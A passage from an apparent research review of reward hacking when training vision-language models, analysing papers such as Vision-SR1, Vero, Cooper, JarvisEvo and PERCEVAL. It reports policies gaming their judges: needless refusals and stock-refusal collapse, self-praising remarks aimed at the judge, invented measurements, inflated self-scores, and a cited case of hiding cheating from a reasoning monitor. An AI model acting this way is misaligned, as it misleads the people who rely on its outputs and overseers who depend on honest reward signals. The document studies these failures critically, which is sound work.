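Checking outputs against a reference therefore seems to help, but some of the advantage may come from how Yao and colleagues measured it. The answer-aware reward trains the policy to use the reference's words, and the evaluator is also given a reference response when scoring outputs. The two rewards also differ in their refusal scores, so the word-matching term may not account for the whole improvement. RHR fell by about 17 points at both 2B and 4B, which is too much to attribute to the choice of test questions. At 8B and 32B it fell by 4.6 and 6.4 points, which is close to what sampling error alone could produce with 320 questions.

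Larger models hacked less under all three rewards. This makes sense for over-refusal, because a model that recognises risky requests more reliably has less reason to refuse when in doubt. But the hacking rate under the outcome-only reward hardly changed between 8B and 32B. All four models belong to one family, and Yao and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the shape of the trend is uncertain.

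Adding ambiguous questions raised the rates further. At 2B, the RHR rose from 42.6 to 48.1 per cent under the outcome-only reward and from 27.7 to 36.7 per cent under the evidence-aware one. The outcome-only increase is unsurprising, since that reward favours refusing ambiguous requests that the reference response answers. Under the answer-aware reward, which favours answering them, the RHR still rose by 3.3 to 5.1 points. Yao and colleagues blame reward design rather than question difficulty, but difficulty could well explain this smaller rise. The evaluator may also make more mistakes on requests whose risk is unclear.

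In a separate test on chart questions, a reward for format alone grew 4.7-fold while accuracy grew 1.1-fold. These multiples depend on the starting values, and a model that begins with poor formatting can easily gain a lot of reward. Accuracy still improved slightly, so the drop in the evaluator's quality scores during training is clearer evidence of a problem.

### Whether a more reliable verifier makes visual evidence useful

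Adding keyword-checked evidence to the answer-aware reward raised the RHR of the four models by 2.2, 3.4, 2.7 and 2.2 points, in order from smallest to largest. Yao and colleagues suggest that the policies learned to mention objects for credit without using the image properly, which they call evidence hacking. On chart questions, they replaced the word list with a judge that looked at the image and classed each output as grounded, partly grounded or not grounded. The RHR fell from 10.0 to 8.5 per cent. They conclude that visual evidence helps only when the program or model that checks it (the verifier) is reliable.

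Yao and colleagues used the judge only for charts and the keyword verifier only for safety questions, so the experiment can't isolate the verifier's effect from the task's. Refusals matter far less for charts than for safety questions, and a chart usually has a definite number or label to check. The rewards also differed in form. The keyword reward included a bonus for listed items and a penalty for unlisted words, whereas the judge gave a single score. Separating these effects would have required running both verifiers on both kinds of question.

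Some of the improvement on charts may also come from the policy learning to agree with the evaluator. Qwen3-VL-235B judged answers during chart training and also evaluated the results. One part of the appendix states that the evaluator was never used in training, but the description of the chart reward contradicts this, and the main text confirms that the judge and evaluator are the same model. Its instructions differed between the two roles, but it can still make the same mistakes in both. For example, if Qwen3-VL-235B tends to misread small bars, a policy that learns to misread them in the same way will earn reward during training and may also score higher in the evaluation.

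The differences are also small. A rise of 2.2 points is about seven answers out of 320. For two independent samples of this size, the margin of error would be roughly 5 to 7 points at these rates. The true margin may be narrower because both policies answered the same questions. The keyword version also did worse at all four sizes, so the pattern deserves some weight. The 1.5-point fall on charts is harder to judge because Yao and colleagues don't give the number of chart questions.

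Even if the increase under keyword checking is real, it may not come from evidence hacking. The evaluator's instructions list needless refusals and generic answers as hacking but don't mention invented visual details, so the RHR is a poor way to detect a policy that names objects to earn reward. The penalty for unlisted words could have caused the increase instead, by discouraging accurate descriptions that use different wording. Training with the bonus and the penalty separately would help distinguish these explanations, as would counting how many of the objects named in the outputs are in the image.

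Evidence from text tasks does support the view that the verifier matters. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions using rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. A single verifier scored the outputs during training, and three judges from different model families evaluated the results. Weak verifiers produced large gains in reward that did not carry over to the judges' scores. This evaluation is less exposed to shared mistakes than Yao and colleagues' chart experiment.

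Mahmoud and colleagues also distinguish a verifier that applies a criterion wrongly from a rubric that leaves out something important. Even with strong verifiers, policies could satisfy the rubric while judges without a rubric rated their responses worse overall. The distinction matters for the word list because a program can count words correctly, but the count reveals little about whether a description is true. Wang and colleagues describe a similar problem in tasks where a model must draw a box around an object. Some models learned to exploit the scoring formula by shrinking the box to a single pixel or stretching it over the whole image, without locating the object. The formula worked as designed, and one remedy was to add a penalty based on box size.

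### Training algorithms under a reward for one sentence

Yao and colleagues also tested an extreme reward that did not depend on the risk label or the image. It gave 5 points for "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request", 1 point for other outputs containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, with deductions for long outputs. The highest-scoring policy under this reward is to give the same refusal to every question, a failure they call template collapse.

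The comparison covered three algorithms, GRPO, RLOO and DAPO, on models of 2B, 4B and 8B parameters. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) sets a rollout's advantage to its reward minus the average reward of the other rollouts in its group. DAPO differs from GRPO partly in how it limits each update. GRPO's RHR was 48 to 53 per cent across the three sizes, and RLOO's was 67 to 68 per cent. DAPO's RHR fell from 67.2 per cent at 2B to 48.5 at 4B and 45.5 at 8B. The summary that GRPO was consistently the most resistant is therefore wrong for 8B, where DAPO had the lowest rate.

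GRPO's apparent resistance to reward hacking may also reflect slow learning. All three algorithms trained for the same number of passes over 500 questions, but the reward rose fastest with RLOO and slowest with GRPO. A policy that has made less progress towards the stock refusal will hack less, so a fairer comparison would stop each run when it reached the same reward.

The size of the rewards can explain the difference in speed. Suppose one of eight rollouts gives the exact refusal and receives a reward of 5, while the other seven receive −1. The mean is −0.25 and the standard deviation is about 1.98, so GRPO gives the refusal an advantage of +2.65. RLOO gives it 5 − (−1) = +6. If every reward were ten times smaller, GRPO's advantage would still be +2.65, but RLOO's would be only +0.6. How much the policy changes also depends on the optimiser and on the penalty for drifting from the original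 model. It is still risky to infer from one reward of +5 that GRPO is generally safer, because GRPO can turn a difference of 0.1 into a strong push towards wrong answers, as the shuffling penalty on video questions showed.

RLOO's nearly constant RHR is also suspicious. The evaluator doesn't count a correct refusal of a risky request as hacking, so a policy that refuses everything has an RHR roughly equal to the share of benign questions in the test. If that share was about two thirds, RLOO had already collapsed into refusing everything at every model size, as had DAPO at 2B. Yao and colleagues don't report how many of the 500 test questions were benign, but they describe near-total template collapse in their worst runs.

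The paper attributes DAPO's improvement with size to its separate upper and lower limits on updates. However, its appendix lists only one limit for DAPO, which makes this explanation doubtful. The improvement could also come from variation between runs, so a second run at each size would be the first check.

With ordinary rewards, the choice of algorithm seems to matter much less. *Vero* (Sarch, Cai et al., 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on five categories of visual task and got average scores of 54.3 with GRPO, 54.3 with DAPO and 54.7 with GSPO, another variant of GRPO. It did not test RLOO, and the runs were short.

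### A policy that praised its own descriptions

Vero is a set of open VLMs that Sarch and colleagues trained on 600,000 examples from 59 datasets. Most of the examples have answers that a program can check, such as a number, a multiple-choice letter or the position of an object. Descriptions and other open-ended responses can't be checked this way. Training with a standard answer checker lowered the average score on captioning and instruction following from 64.8 to 34.3, even though scores in the other categories rose. In a related run without open-ended training examples, the model gave terse answers to every kind of request.

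Sarch and colleagues therefore used a language model, Qwen3-32B, to judge open-ended outputs. The judge doesn't receive the image. It compares the output with a reference answer, if there is one, and gives a score from 1 to 10, which the training program converts to a reward between 0 and 1.

In preliminary runs, the policy began adding remarks that seemed aimed at the judge. One output included the claim that it "exhaustively documents every distinguishable visual element", and another ended with a statement that it met all the requirements. Outputs also contained details that a person couldn't reliably determine from a screenshot, including a 15-pixel gap between two login fields and exact colour codes for a gradient. Such details make a description look thorough, and a judge without the image can't check them directly.

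Sarch and colleagues responded by rewriting the judge's instructions. The judge must now give a score of 1, which converts to a reward of 0, to any output that contains a claim about its own quality or completeness or a note addressed to the judge. An output that would otherwise score 7 therefore loses its entire judge reward of 0.67 if it includes a single self-congratulatory sentence. The instructions also tell the judge to lower the score for padding and inflated language. Sarch and colleagues report that these changes were enough to overcome the hacking.

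That is believable for self-praise, because the judge can detect it from the text alone. But Sarch and colleagues give no rates for either version of the instructions, and their account rests on examples from preliminary runs. A policy might also find new ways to get high scores from the judge that the list of violations doesn't cover. This is a general weakness of judges that stay fixed while the policy changes.

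With judged open-ended examples in the training mix, the captioning and instruction-following score was 70.6, compared with 34.3 with the answer checker and 64.8 for the original model. The increase from 34.3 is strong evidence that the terse answers were gone. The gain over the original model is less certain because Sarch and colleagues also used Qwen3-32B for benchmarks that require a text judge, so part of the gain may reflect the kinds of answers Qwen3-32B rates highly.

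The invented measurements are harder to rule out. If a reference description doesn't mention the distance between two login fields, the judge can penalise a figure of 15 pixels as excessive detail but can't check whether it is false. People could compare the descriptions from before and after the change in instructions with the screenshots, to see whether the policy stopped inventing measurements as well as praising itself.

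## Fixed labels and fixed judges while the model changes

Sarch and colleagues had to rewrite their judge's instructions because the policy had started tailoring its outputs to the judge. The judge stayed fixed within a run, while every training step changed the policy. Some researchers consider this mismatch a basic weakness of external visual rewards and argue that a model should therefore generate its own rewards. If they are right, even a good label or judge becomes less reliable as training continues.

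### The claim in Vision-SR1

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *Vision-SR1* for a method in which a model tests its own description of the image. In the August 2025 abstract, they wrote that external signals cannot adapt to the changing policy, and that the resulting distribution shift can lead to reward hacking. Distribution shift here means that the outputs being scored no longer resemble those the signal was built for. In the April 2026 abstract, they objected instead that external signals can add latency, the time training spends waiting for a judge. They kept the claim about distribution shift in the introduction, with a citation to a 2023 paper on text models by Gao, Schulman and Hilton.

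No experiment in the main text of *Vision-SR1* measures drift. A suitable test would train two policies on the same data, one with a fixed visual reward and one with an updated reward, and check how often each reward was wrong as training progressed. *Vision-SR1* includes Perception-R1, a model trained with external visual annotations, among its baselines, but Li and colleagues used the published model because they did not have the annotations to retrain it. Perception-R1 averaged 45.2 on seven benchmarks, compared with 52.2 for the 7-billion-parameter Vision-SR1. A policy trained on Vision-SR1's own questions without a visual reward averaged 50.7, so most of that gap probably comes from the training data.

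The latency argument is easier to defend. A proprietary judge has to score every rollout at every step, which Li and colleagues estimate would more than double the cost of training, and a local judge occupies at least one GPU. These are practical reasons to avoid an outside judge, but they aren't evidence that outside judges lead to reward hacking.

### What stays fixed, and how it can fail

The term "external signals" covers several things that fail in different ways. One is a fixed label, such as a record that a photograph shows four people. Nothing the policy learns can make that label false. Vision-SR1 depends on an answer key, which is fixed in the same sense. Errors can still go undetected when a label is true, because it covers only what somebody chose to record. If the policy also starts describing the people's clothes, it can invent the colours without penalty. This gap grows if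 training moves the policy towards subjects that the labels leave out.

A label also needs a matching rule to decide whether an output agrees with it. Yao and colleagues' keyword check ignored negation, so it was faulty from the start of training. A policy may take time to exploit such a flaw, but the rule hasn't become outdated, and the remedy is a better rule.

A learned judge comes closest to what Li and colleagues describe. Wang and colleagues explain that strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in the judge's training data, and that superficial signs of quality dominate the scores of these outputs. For example, a judge might accept 5 per cent of ordinary wrong answers but 90 per cent of wrong answers that end with "I have verified each step". If 1 per cent of wrong answers end this way before training, the judge accepts 5.85 per cent of all wrong answers. If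 training raises that share to 50 per cent, the judge accepts 47.5 per cent.

Neither of the judge's two error rates has changed in this example. A developer who tested the judge on the starting policy's outputs would have correctly found it fairly accurate. Retraining the judge on current outputs could solve this problem, but it would not supply the missing labels about clothes.

### The overoptimisation curve

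Li and colleagues cite *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how far a policy can optimise an imperfect reward model before the results get worse. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model, the gold model, in place of human preferences. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its judgements. They then trained each policy against one proxy, which stayed fixed, and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy's score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose and then fell.

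For reinforcement learning, they fitted the change in gold score with the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from where they started. The constant α reflects how much the policy gains early on, and β reflects how quickly those gains erode. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), which is about 2.7 times as far from the start. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for instance, the gold score peaks at 1.36 above its starting value when d is 2.7. By d = 7.4 the whole gain has gone, and further training leaves the policy worse than it was at the beginning.

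Gao, Schulman and Hilton also calculated what would happen if developers replaced the reward model at regular intervals. Suppose training has k rounds, each covers a distance of d/k, and each starts a fresh curve with the same constants. The total gain is then

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

In the example, replacing the reward model once, halfway to d = 7.4, would raise the gain from zero to 2.56. This is the best theoretical support for updating a judge, but it assumes that each new reward model is as reliable for the changed policy as the first was for the original one. It is unclear whether that holds in practice.

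The experiments are weaker support for the claim in *Vision-SR1*. They show that a fixed, learned reward model can fail under enough optimisation, and later work on reward hacking has built on that finding. But they don't compare a fixed model with an updated one, and they don't involve images or factual labels. Larger reward models also held up better, which suggests that the quality of a fixed judge matters as well as how out of date it is.

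### Annotations and checklists for perception

Perception-R1 combines labels and a judge in one reward. Xiao and colleagues (2025) collected worked solutions from a proprietary multimodal model and kept those that reached the correct answer. They used a language model to extract short statements about the image from each solution, such as which two lines in a figure are parallel. During reinforcement learning, another language model judges how many of these statements the policy's output reflects. The output earns a perception reward that depends on this number, in addition to the usual reward for a correct answer.

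The annotations can be wrong, because a model can reach the correct answer after misdescribing the image. The error does not grow as the policy changes, but training will keep rewarding it. The annotations can also be incomplete. If they come from a solution that uses the angles of a triangle, a policy that solves the problem from the side lengths may lose credit for a correct reading, and false statements about anything else in the figure may go unnoticed. Changes in the policy are mainly a problem for the language model that compares its output with the annotations. Because this judge sees only text, the policy could learn phrasings that the judge accepts too easily, such as a description that hedges between two possible values.

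*Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) introduces PEARL, which avoids scoring descriptions. According to the paper, scores for long, unstructured text depend heavily on phrasing and repetition, which often leads to "perception reward hacking". This objection differs from the one in *Vision-SR1* because a noisy score is a problem even if the policy never changes.

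PEARL instead turns each training question and its answer into a perception checklist, a set of smaller questions about what the policy must see to solve the task. These questions cover skills such as identifying objects, counting, reading trends and recognising geometric arrangements. If the main question is how many bars in a chart exceed 50, the checklist might include how many bars there are and how tall the third one is. The policy answers the checklist in separate rollouts and earns a perception reward for its answers. Training reinforces its reasoning about the main question only if it passes the checklist.

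A matching rule or a judge is unlikely to misgrade short answers with a definite key, so the main risk is what the checklist fails to cover. A policy that reads the bars correctly when asked about them can still ignore them when it answers the main question, because the two answers come from different rollouts. The policy may also be able to guess some checklist answers from the wording of the questions. A fixed checklist can also become too easy. Once every rollout passes, GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero and the gate is always open, so the checklist no longer provides a training signal, even though its answers are still correct.

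### A fixed and an updated judge for mathematics

The most direct comparison comes from text. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models on 10,000 mathematics problems with GRPO, comparing three kinds of reward. The first came from Math-Verify, a fixed answer checker. The second came from VerifyRM, a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model that scores each output from 0 to 1, given the problem and the reference answer. The third, called Cooper, also used VerifyRM but kept training it during the run.

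To build the reward model VerifyRM, Hong and colleagues collected solutions from 11 language models and kept the 58,700 to which Math-Verify and a larger model gave the same label. VerifyRM correctly judged 89.42 per cent of the mathematics items in VerifyBench, a test for automated judges, compared with 79.93 per cent for Math-Verify.

With the fixed VerifyRM, accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 58 per cent to below 52 per cent around step 120, while the training reward rose to nearly 1.0. The policy had learned to produce outputs that the judge scored highly whether or not the answer was right. With the updated judge, the reward stayed at about 0.5 and accuracy continued to improve. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged from the individual scores on five benchmarks.

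| Model | Before training | Math-Verify | Fixed VerifyRM | Updated VerifyRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.6 | 57.5 | 29.2 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.5 | 42.2 | 24.8 | 42.7 |

With the fixed VerifyRM, the Qwen model's final MATH500 score was 29.7, so accuracy presumably kept falling after the drop at step 120. The paper reports an average of 38.91 for Qwen in this condition, which doesn't match the five scores it lists.

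The collapse is large and occurred with both models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But Math-Verify was also fixed and came within about half a point of the updated judge, so being fixed was not enough to cause the failure. Math-Verify's mistakes are mostly wrong rejections, which slow learning but give the policy nothing to exploit. On VerifyBench it accepted only 345 of 549 correct answers, but it also accepted only 15 incorrect ones, which are the mistakes a policy can exploit.

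The updated judge also depends on the fixed rule. For each problem, Cooper picks a rollout that Math-Verify accepts and has an assistant model rewrite it to end in a wrong answer, which Math-Verify must reject. VerifyRM learns to score the original above the rewrite. If no rollout passes the rule, Cooper skips the update for that problem.

This procedure trains VerifyRM to detect when an otherwise similar solution has the wrong answer, which may make tricks less effective in general. It never shows VerifyRM the policy's own successful tricks as examples of bad outputs. Hong and colleagues attribute the benefit to the judge adapting as the policy changes, but it may have come from the additional training alone. They could have tested this by training VerifyRM in advance on the same number of pairs generated from the starting policy, then keeping it fixed. If that judge also resisted reward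 hacking, the timing of the updates would matter less than their content.

During Cooper's training, VerifyRM's accuracy on VerifyBench stayed at about 89.7 per cent, almost the same as the fixed version's 89.42 per cent. Only training with the fixed version collapsed, so accuracy on a standard test is a poor guide to how reliable a judge will remain when a model is trained against it.

### A fixed and an updated judge for photo editing

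In *JarvisEvo*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a comparison with images. Their policy, built on Qwen3-VL-8B, uses Adobe Lightroom tools to edit a photograph according to an instruction, then scores the result. In the full method, these scores supply part of the reward, and an edit earns more if its score beats those of the other edits in its group. Meanwhile, the policy trains as an evaluator on 10,000 edits that already have scores, earning more reward the closer its score is to the existing one.

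For comparison, Lin and colleagues tested two versions without evaluator training. One used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a fixed outside judge, and the other used the policy's own scores. They had GPT-4o rate the edits from 0 to 10 and also measured the average pixel difference from a reference edit, where lower is better.

| Training | Overall rating | Pixel difference |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 8.26 | 9.97 |
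| Fixed Gemini judge | 8.14 | 10.01 |
| Own scores, no evaluator training | 7.78 | 12.43 |
| Own scores with evaluator training | 8.54 | 8.25 |

The two measures rank the four versions the same way, so the result is less likely to reflect GPT-4o's preferences. Lin and colleagues attribute the Gemini result to the judge being fixed. Late in that run, the policy's predicted scores kept rising although its edits were worse than those of the full method.

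However, the two conditions differ in other ways. The Gemini run added a reward for predicting Gemini's scores, which could have interfered with the policy's training on editing or trained it to inflate its own ratings. The evaluator in the full method may also have been more accurate. After training, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the reference scores on a test set, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from the same family as the fixed judge. That test set came from the same collection as the evaluator's training data, which favours the trained evaluator.

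The labels in the full method were fixed as well. Lin and colleagues describe them as human-annotated, but Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the scores and three people then reviewed them. The labelled edits came from a dataset assembled before reinforcement learning, so although the evaluator changed during training, it never received correct scores for the policy's newest outputs. Fixed labels would be an odd solution to distribution shift. A simpler interpretation is that regular practice on checked examples stopped the policy from drifting towards generous scores for itself.

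The policy that scored itself without evaluator training did worse than the one scored by the fixed judge. Its scoring changed as the policy changed, which addresses the objection to external signals, but nothing kept the scores accurate.

### A judge that was wrong from the start

A fixed judge can fail without any drift. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) used a VLM to decide whether a simulated robot had completed its task. The VLM received the video and an instruction and returned 1 for success or 0 for failure. On the Assemble-Nut task, the VLM's reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task in any of five runs.

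The reward curve looks like the one from the fixed VerifyRM, but the cause appears to be simpler. The VLM often reported success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up an object that it was supposed to put somewhere else. Picking up the object is part of any correct attempt, so the policy could exploit this error without discovering strange outputs. To show drift, Gumbsch and colleagues would need a judge that was reliable on early attempts and became less reliable on later ones.

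Their remedy also suggests that age was not the problem. Before training the robot, they take a few expert demonstrations, typically 3 to 10, and cut each one off at every possible point. This gives them many clips in which the task is unfinished and some in which it is complete. A second VLM proposes better wording for the judge's instruction, and the method keeps whichever wording scores highest on

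TNR + 0.01 × TPR

where TNR (true negative rate) is the share of unfinished clips that the judge correctly rejects, and TPR (true positive rate) is the share of finished clips that it correctly accepts. The formula puts nearly all the weight on avoiding false success. An instruction that makes the judge reject everything would still score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, so Gumbsch and colleagues repeat the search from different starting points and keep the best result.

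The chosen instruction stays fixed throughout training. Gumbsch and colleagues report that it led to better policies than other VLM judges across a range of simulated tasks and that it also worked on a real robot, so a better fixed judge was enough here. The judge could still fail later, because every unfinished clip used in the search comes from an expert who was on the way to success. If a robot learned to leave the nut leaning against the peg, that would be a kind of failure the search never included.

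### A perception judge with no reported hacking

*Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (Min, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers the main counter-evidence for VLMs. Its judge, PERCEVAL, checks each claim an output makes about the image and returns the exact words of any claim it judges false. Min and colleagues trained PERCEVAL on outputs from the Qwen2.5-VL models that later served as the starting policies, using annotations from a stronger model. They kept PERCEVAL fixed during reinforcement learning.

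PERCEVAL changes the advantage of individual tokens instead of giving the whole output a score. For token t in rollout i, the new advantage is

A′_{i,t} = A_i − α m_{i,t} |A_i|

where A_i is the ordinary GRPO advantage, m_{i,t} is 1 if the token belongs to a flagged claim and 0 otherwise, and α is the strength of the penalty. Min and colleagues set α to 0.1. In a rollout with an advantage of +1, flagged tokens get +0.9 and the rest keep +1. In a rollout with an advantage of −1, flagged tokens get −1.1.

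Min and colleagues tested for reward hacking by tracking the share of outputs in which PERCEVAL found a hallucination. The share fell at first and then levelled off. They argue that it would have kept falling if the policy had been learning to deceive PERCEVAL, and conclude that training avoided significant hacking.

This test could not have settled the question, because PERCEVAL supplied both the penalty and the measurement. Suppose 40 per cent of outputs contain a hallucination and PERCEVAL catches 80 per cent of them. Ignoring false alarms, it flags 32 per cent of outputs. If training cuts hallucinations to 25 per cent of outputs and the detection rate holds, the flagged share falls to 20 per cent. The flagged share also falls to 20 per cent if hallucinations stay at 40 per cent but the policy learns to phrase them so that PERCEVAL catches only half. Both the drop in hallucinations and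 the drop in detection can level off. A policy could also avoid flags by making fewer claims about the image, since PERCEVAL only checks the claims an output makes.

Benchmark results give some independent reassurance. On V*, a visual search benchmark that tests finding small objects in large images, accuracy rose from 80.10 per cent with plain GRPO to 83.25 with PERCEVAL for the 3-billion-parameter model, and from 84.29 to 86.39 for the 7-billion-parameter model. V* has only 191 questions, so these gains amount to six and four questions. Scores on most other benchmarks also improved, though the larger model lost 0.7 points on ChartQA. The results show no sign of the collapse that Hong and colleagues saw. But these benchmarks score only final answers, so they could miss false claims that PERCEVAL had stopped catching.

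The good behaviour may be due more to the mildness of the penalty than to its token-level design. A false claim in a correct rollout still gets 90 per cent of the usual reinforcement, so the policy gains little by hiding it. When Min and colleagues raised α to 0.3, accuracy on V* fell to 78.53 per cent, below plain GRPO. They suggest that the stronger penalty also punished harmless words inside flagged claims. Judge errors, or a policy that had learned to evade the judge, could also explain the drop. A much harder test for PERCEVAL would be to have people check a sample of outputs from the start and end of the α = 0.3 run.

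### When the judge and the policy change together

Wang and colleagues warn that updating a judge so that it and the policy adapt to each other often leaves them with shared blind spots. Yao and colleagues' chart judge could already reward a policy for making the same mistakes as the judge. When both models are updated, training can make both more confident in a shared mistake, and their agreement will look like progress. With a fixed judge, people can at least compare scores from early and late in training.

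The survey's evidence for this warning is mixed. It cites work by Baker and colleagues on coding tasks, in which a monitor read the policy's written reasoning to catch cheating. When the monitor's verdicts became part of the reward, the policy could learn to keep cheating while hiding its intentions. Wang and colleagues describe this as the policy adapting to the monitor, which is a danger with any judge, fixed or not. The survey also cites Wolf and colleagues, who found that repeatedly refreshing a reward model reduces overoptimisation only with certain choices about how to update it and which data to carry over.

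In *JarvisEvo*, the same model serves as policy and judge, so every update changes both. Lin and colleagues normally exclude the model's self-evaluation tokens from the editing update, so that training on edits doesn't directly teach it to write higher scores. When they removed both this safeguard and the evaluator training, the model's scores for its own edits approached the maximum while the edits got worse. The overall rating fell to 7.25, the lowest of the versions tested.

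The successful versions of Cooper and JarvisEvo both used information that the policy could not influence. Cooper had Math-Verify and the reference answers, and JarvisEvo had a set of checked scores. Neither result shows that an updated judge can work without fixed information. Such information is harder to find for image descriptions, because programs like Math-Verify can't check them. A developer can collect labels, which brings back the problem of coverage, or use the answer key, which only tests whether a description leads to the right answer.

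## Vision-SR1: a model tests its own description of the image

Vision-SR1 has a model describe an image, then rewards the description if the same model can reach the right answer from only the description and the question. This tests the description indirectly, because an answer key can't show whether a description is true. Li, Yu and colleagues introduced the method in *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* in August 2025, and in 2026 they changed how it assigns the reward.

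*CapWAP* (2020) had earlier used reinforcement learning to train a captioning model on question-answer pairs, rewarding captions that led to correct or partly correct answers. Such captions were rare at first, so training started from a model that had already learned ordinary captioning. Vision-SR1 needs similar preparation before reinforcement learning.

### Two passes through one model

In the image pass, the model receives the image and the question. It writes a description, then its reasoning, then a short answer. Li and colleagues instruct it to make the description self-contained, meaning "detailed enough that can lead to the correct answer". In the text-only pass, the same model receives the question and the description, but not the image or the earlier reasoning, and writes new reasoning and a new answer. The training program compares both answers with the answer key.

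Let a be the answer from the image pass, â the answer from the text-only pass and a* the answer in the key. The two main rewards are

r_ans = 1 if a = a*, otherwise 0

r_visual = 1 if â = a*, otherwise 0

In the 2025 version, the total reward for a rollout is

r = r_visual + r_ans + α r_fmt

where r_fmt measures whether the output follows the required layout and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The advantage is this total minus the group's mean. (The 2025 formula leaves out the division by the standard deviation.) It applies to everything the model wrote in the image pass. The text-only pass only supplies a score, and training does not update the text it produces.

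Before reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on about 9,000 examples so that it would follow the layout. They generated the responses with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For examples with a description, they kept a response only if its final answer was correct and Qwen2.5-VL-7B could also find the answer from the description alone. They then trained the policy with reinforcement learning for one pass through about 47,000 questions from 24 public datasets, which cover mathematics, science and general visual tasks such as reading charts.

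### Sufficient descriptions and true descriptions

Take a chart with six blue bars, whose heights are 62, 48, 55, 71, 39 and 58. The question is how many bars exceed 50, and the key has 4. Here are three possible outcomes:

| Description | What happens in the text-only pass | r_visual |
|---|---|---|
| "Six blue bars: 62, 48, 55, 71, 39, 58" | The model counts correctly and answers 4 | 1 |
| "Nine red bars, four of them above 50" | The model repeats the number and answers 4 | 1 |
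| "Six blue bars: 62, 48, 55, 71, 39, 58" | The model overlooks 55 and answers 3 | 0 |

Li and colleagues consider a description "visually faithful" if it passes, but the false description in the table also passes, even though it gets the number and colour of the bars wrong. A less obvious error, such as misreading 55 as 75, would pass too, because the count would still be four. The reward tests only whether this reader can answer this question from the description. Li and colleagues also say their filter guarantees that the fine-tuning examples are free of false positives. However, the filter only rejects descriptions that don't lead to the answer, so it can't detect a false description that does.

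The misread description is a less serious problem, because an accurate description should pass more often than a vague one. But the formula uses only one text-only answer per description, so individual rewards are noisy. If a good description leads to the right answer 90 per cent of the time and a poor one 40 per cent, then with one answer each, the good description scores higher in 54 per cent of comparisons, ties in 42 per cent and loses in 4 per cent. With eight answers each, it would score higher about 98 per cent of the time. More answers would not catch the red bars, because they never affect the result.

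In their 2025 paper, Li and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the reward based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They argue that a reward for the final answer alone mainly ties answers to the question. The visual reward also ties answers to the image, they argue, because it forces the description to share a lot of information with the image.

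The text-only pass gets information about the image only through the description, but the description needs very little information to earn the reward. One bit, the answer itself, is enough for a yes-or-no question, and two bits are enough for a question with four options. Everything else in the description can be false without reducing the reward. If the wording of the question gives the answer away, the description doesn't have to contain anything about the image.

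The visual reward does not affect the advantages if all the descriptions in a group pass, or if they all fail because the problem is too hard for the reader. The reward can therefore improve descriptions only on questions that the reader sometimes answers correctly, and only if the reader's success depends on what the description contains.

### The earlier reward in Visionary-R1

Visionary-R1, published three months earlier, used almost the same test. Xia and colleagues set the total reward to

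R = r_a + r_f + 0.1 r_c

where r_a is for a correct answer, r_f for the right format and r_c for a description from which a language model can answer the question. All three are 0 or 1.

Li and colleagues include Visionary-R1 as a baseline, but they appear to be mistaken in attributing its visual reward to an external text-only language model. Xia and colleagues, who developed Visionary-R1, write that they used "the LLM component of the policy model", and they describe it the same way in the caption to their overview diagram. Vision-SR1 uses the whole VLM to read the description, but the difference is small because the vision encoder has nothing to process without an image.

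The mistake also affects the comparison between the two methods. Li and colleagues did not retrain Visionary-R1 on their own 47,000 questions because, they said, it needed undisclosed outside supervision. If Visionary-R1's reader was part of the policy, they could have retrained the model, and a comparison on the same data would have shown what their changes contributed.

Those changes include the weight of the visual reward, which counts as much as a correct answer in Vision-SR1 and a tenth as much in Visionary-R1. Visionary-R1 also asks for an exhaustive description of the image, while Vision-SR1 asks for one that helps to answer the question. Finally, Visionary-R1 starts reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without example descriptions.

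### From one summed reward to separate advantages

Suppose the policy produces four rollouts for the bar question, all in the correct format. In the first, the description passes and the final answer is right. In the second, only the final answer is right, perhaps because the policy guessed after a vague description. In the third, the description passes, but the policy makes a reasoning error and gives the wrong answer. In the fourth, the description fails and the answer is wrong. The advantages under each scheme are as follows.

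| Rollout | Visionary-R1 | Vision-SR1, summed | Vision-SR1, visual only | Vision-SR1, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | +1.09 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Only the final answer right | +0.90 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Only the description passes | −0.90 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Both wrong | −1.09 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

(The Visionary-R1 column is on a different scale, because that method divides by the standard deviation. The last two columns apply the 2025 rule of subtracting the mean to each reward separately.)

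Under Visionary-R1, a right answer with an inadequate description gets nearly as much credit as a right answer with a good one. Vision-SR1's summed reward removes that credit. But it also gives an advantage of zero to the rollout with a good description and a reasoning error, so training does not reinforce the good description.

Li and colleagues address this in the 2026 versions with Multi-Reward Policy Optimization. The conference abstract, *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition and Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, describes separate advantages and log probabilities for the two rewards, whose contributions are then added. The April 2026 version gives each reward its own loss and its own KL term, which penalizes drift from the original model.

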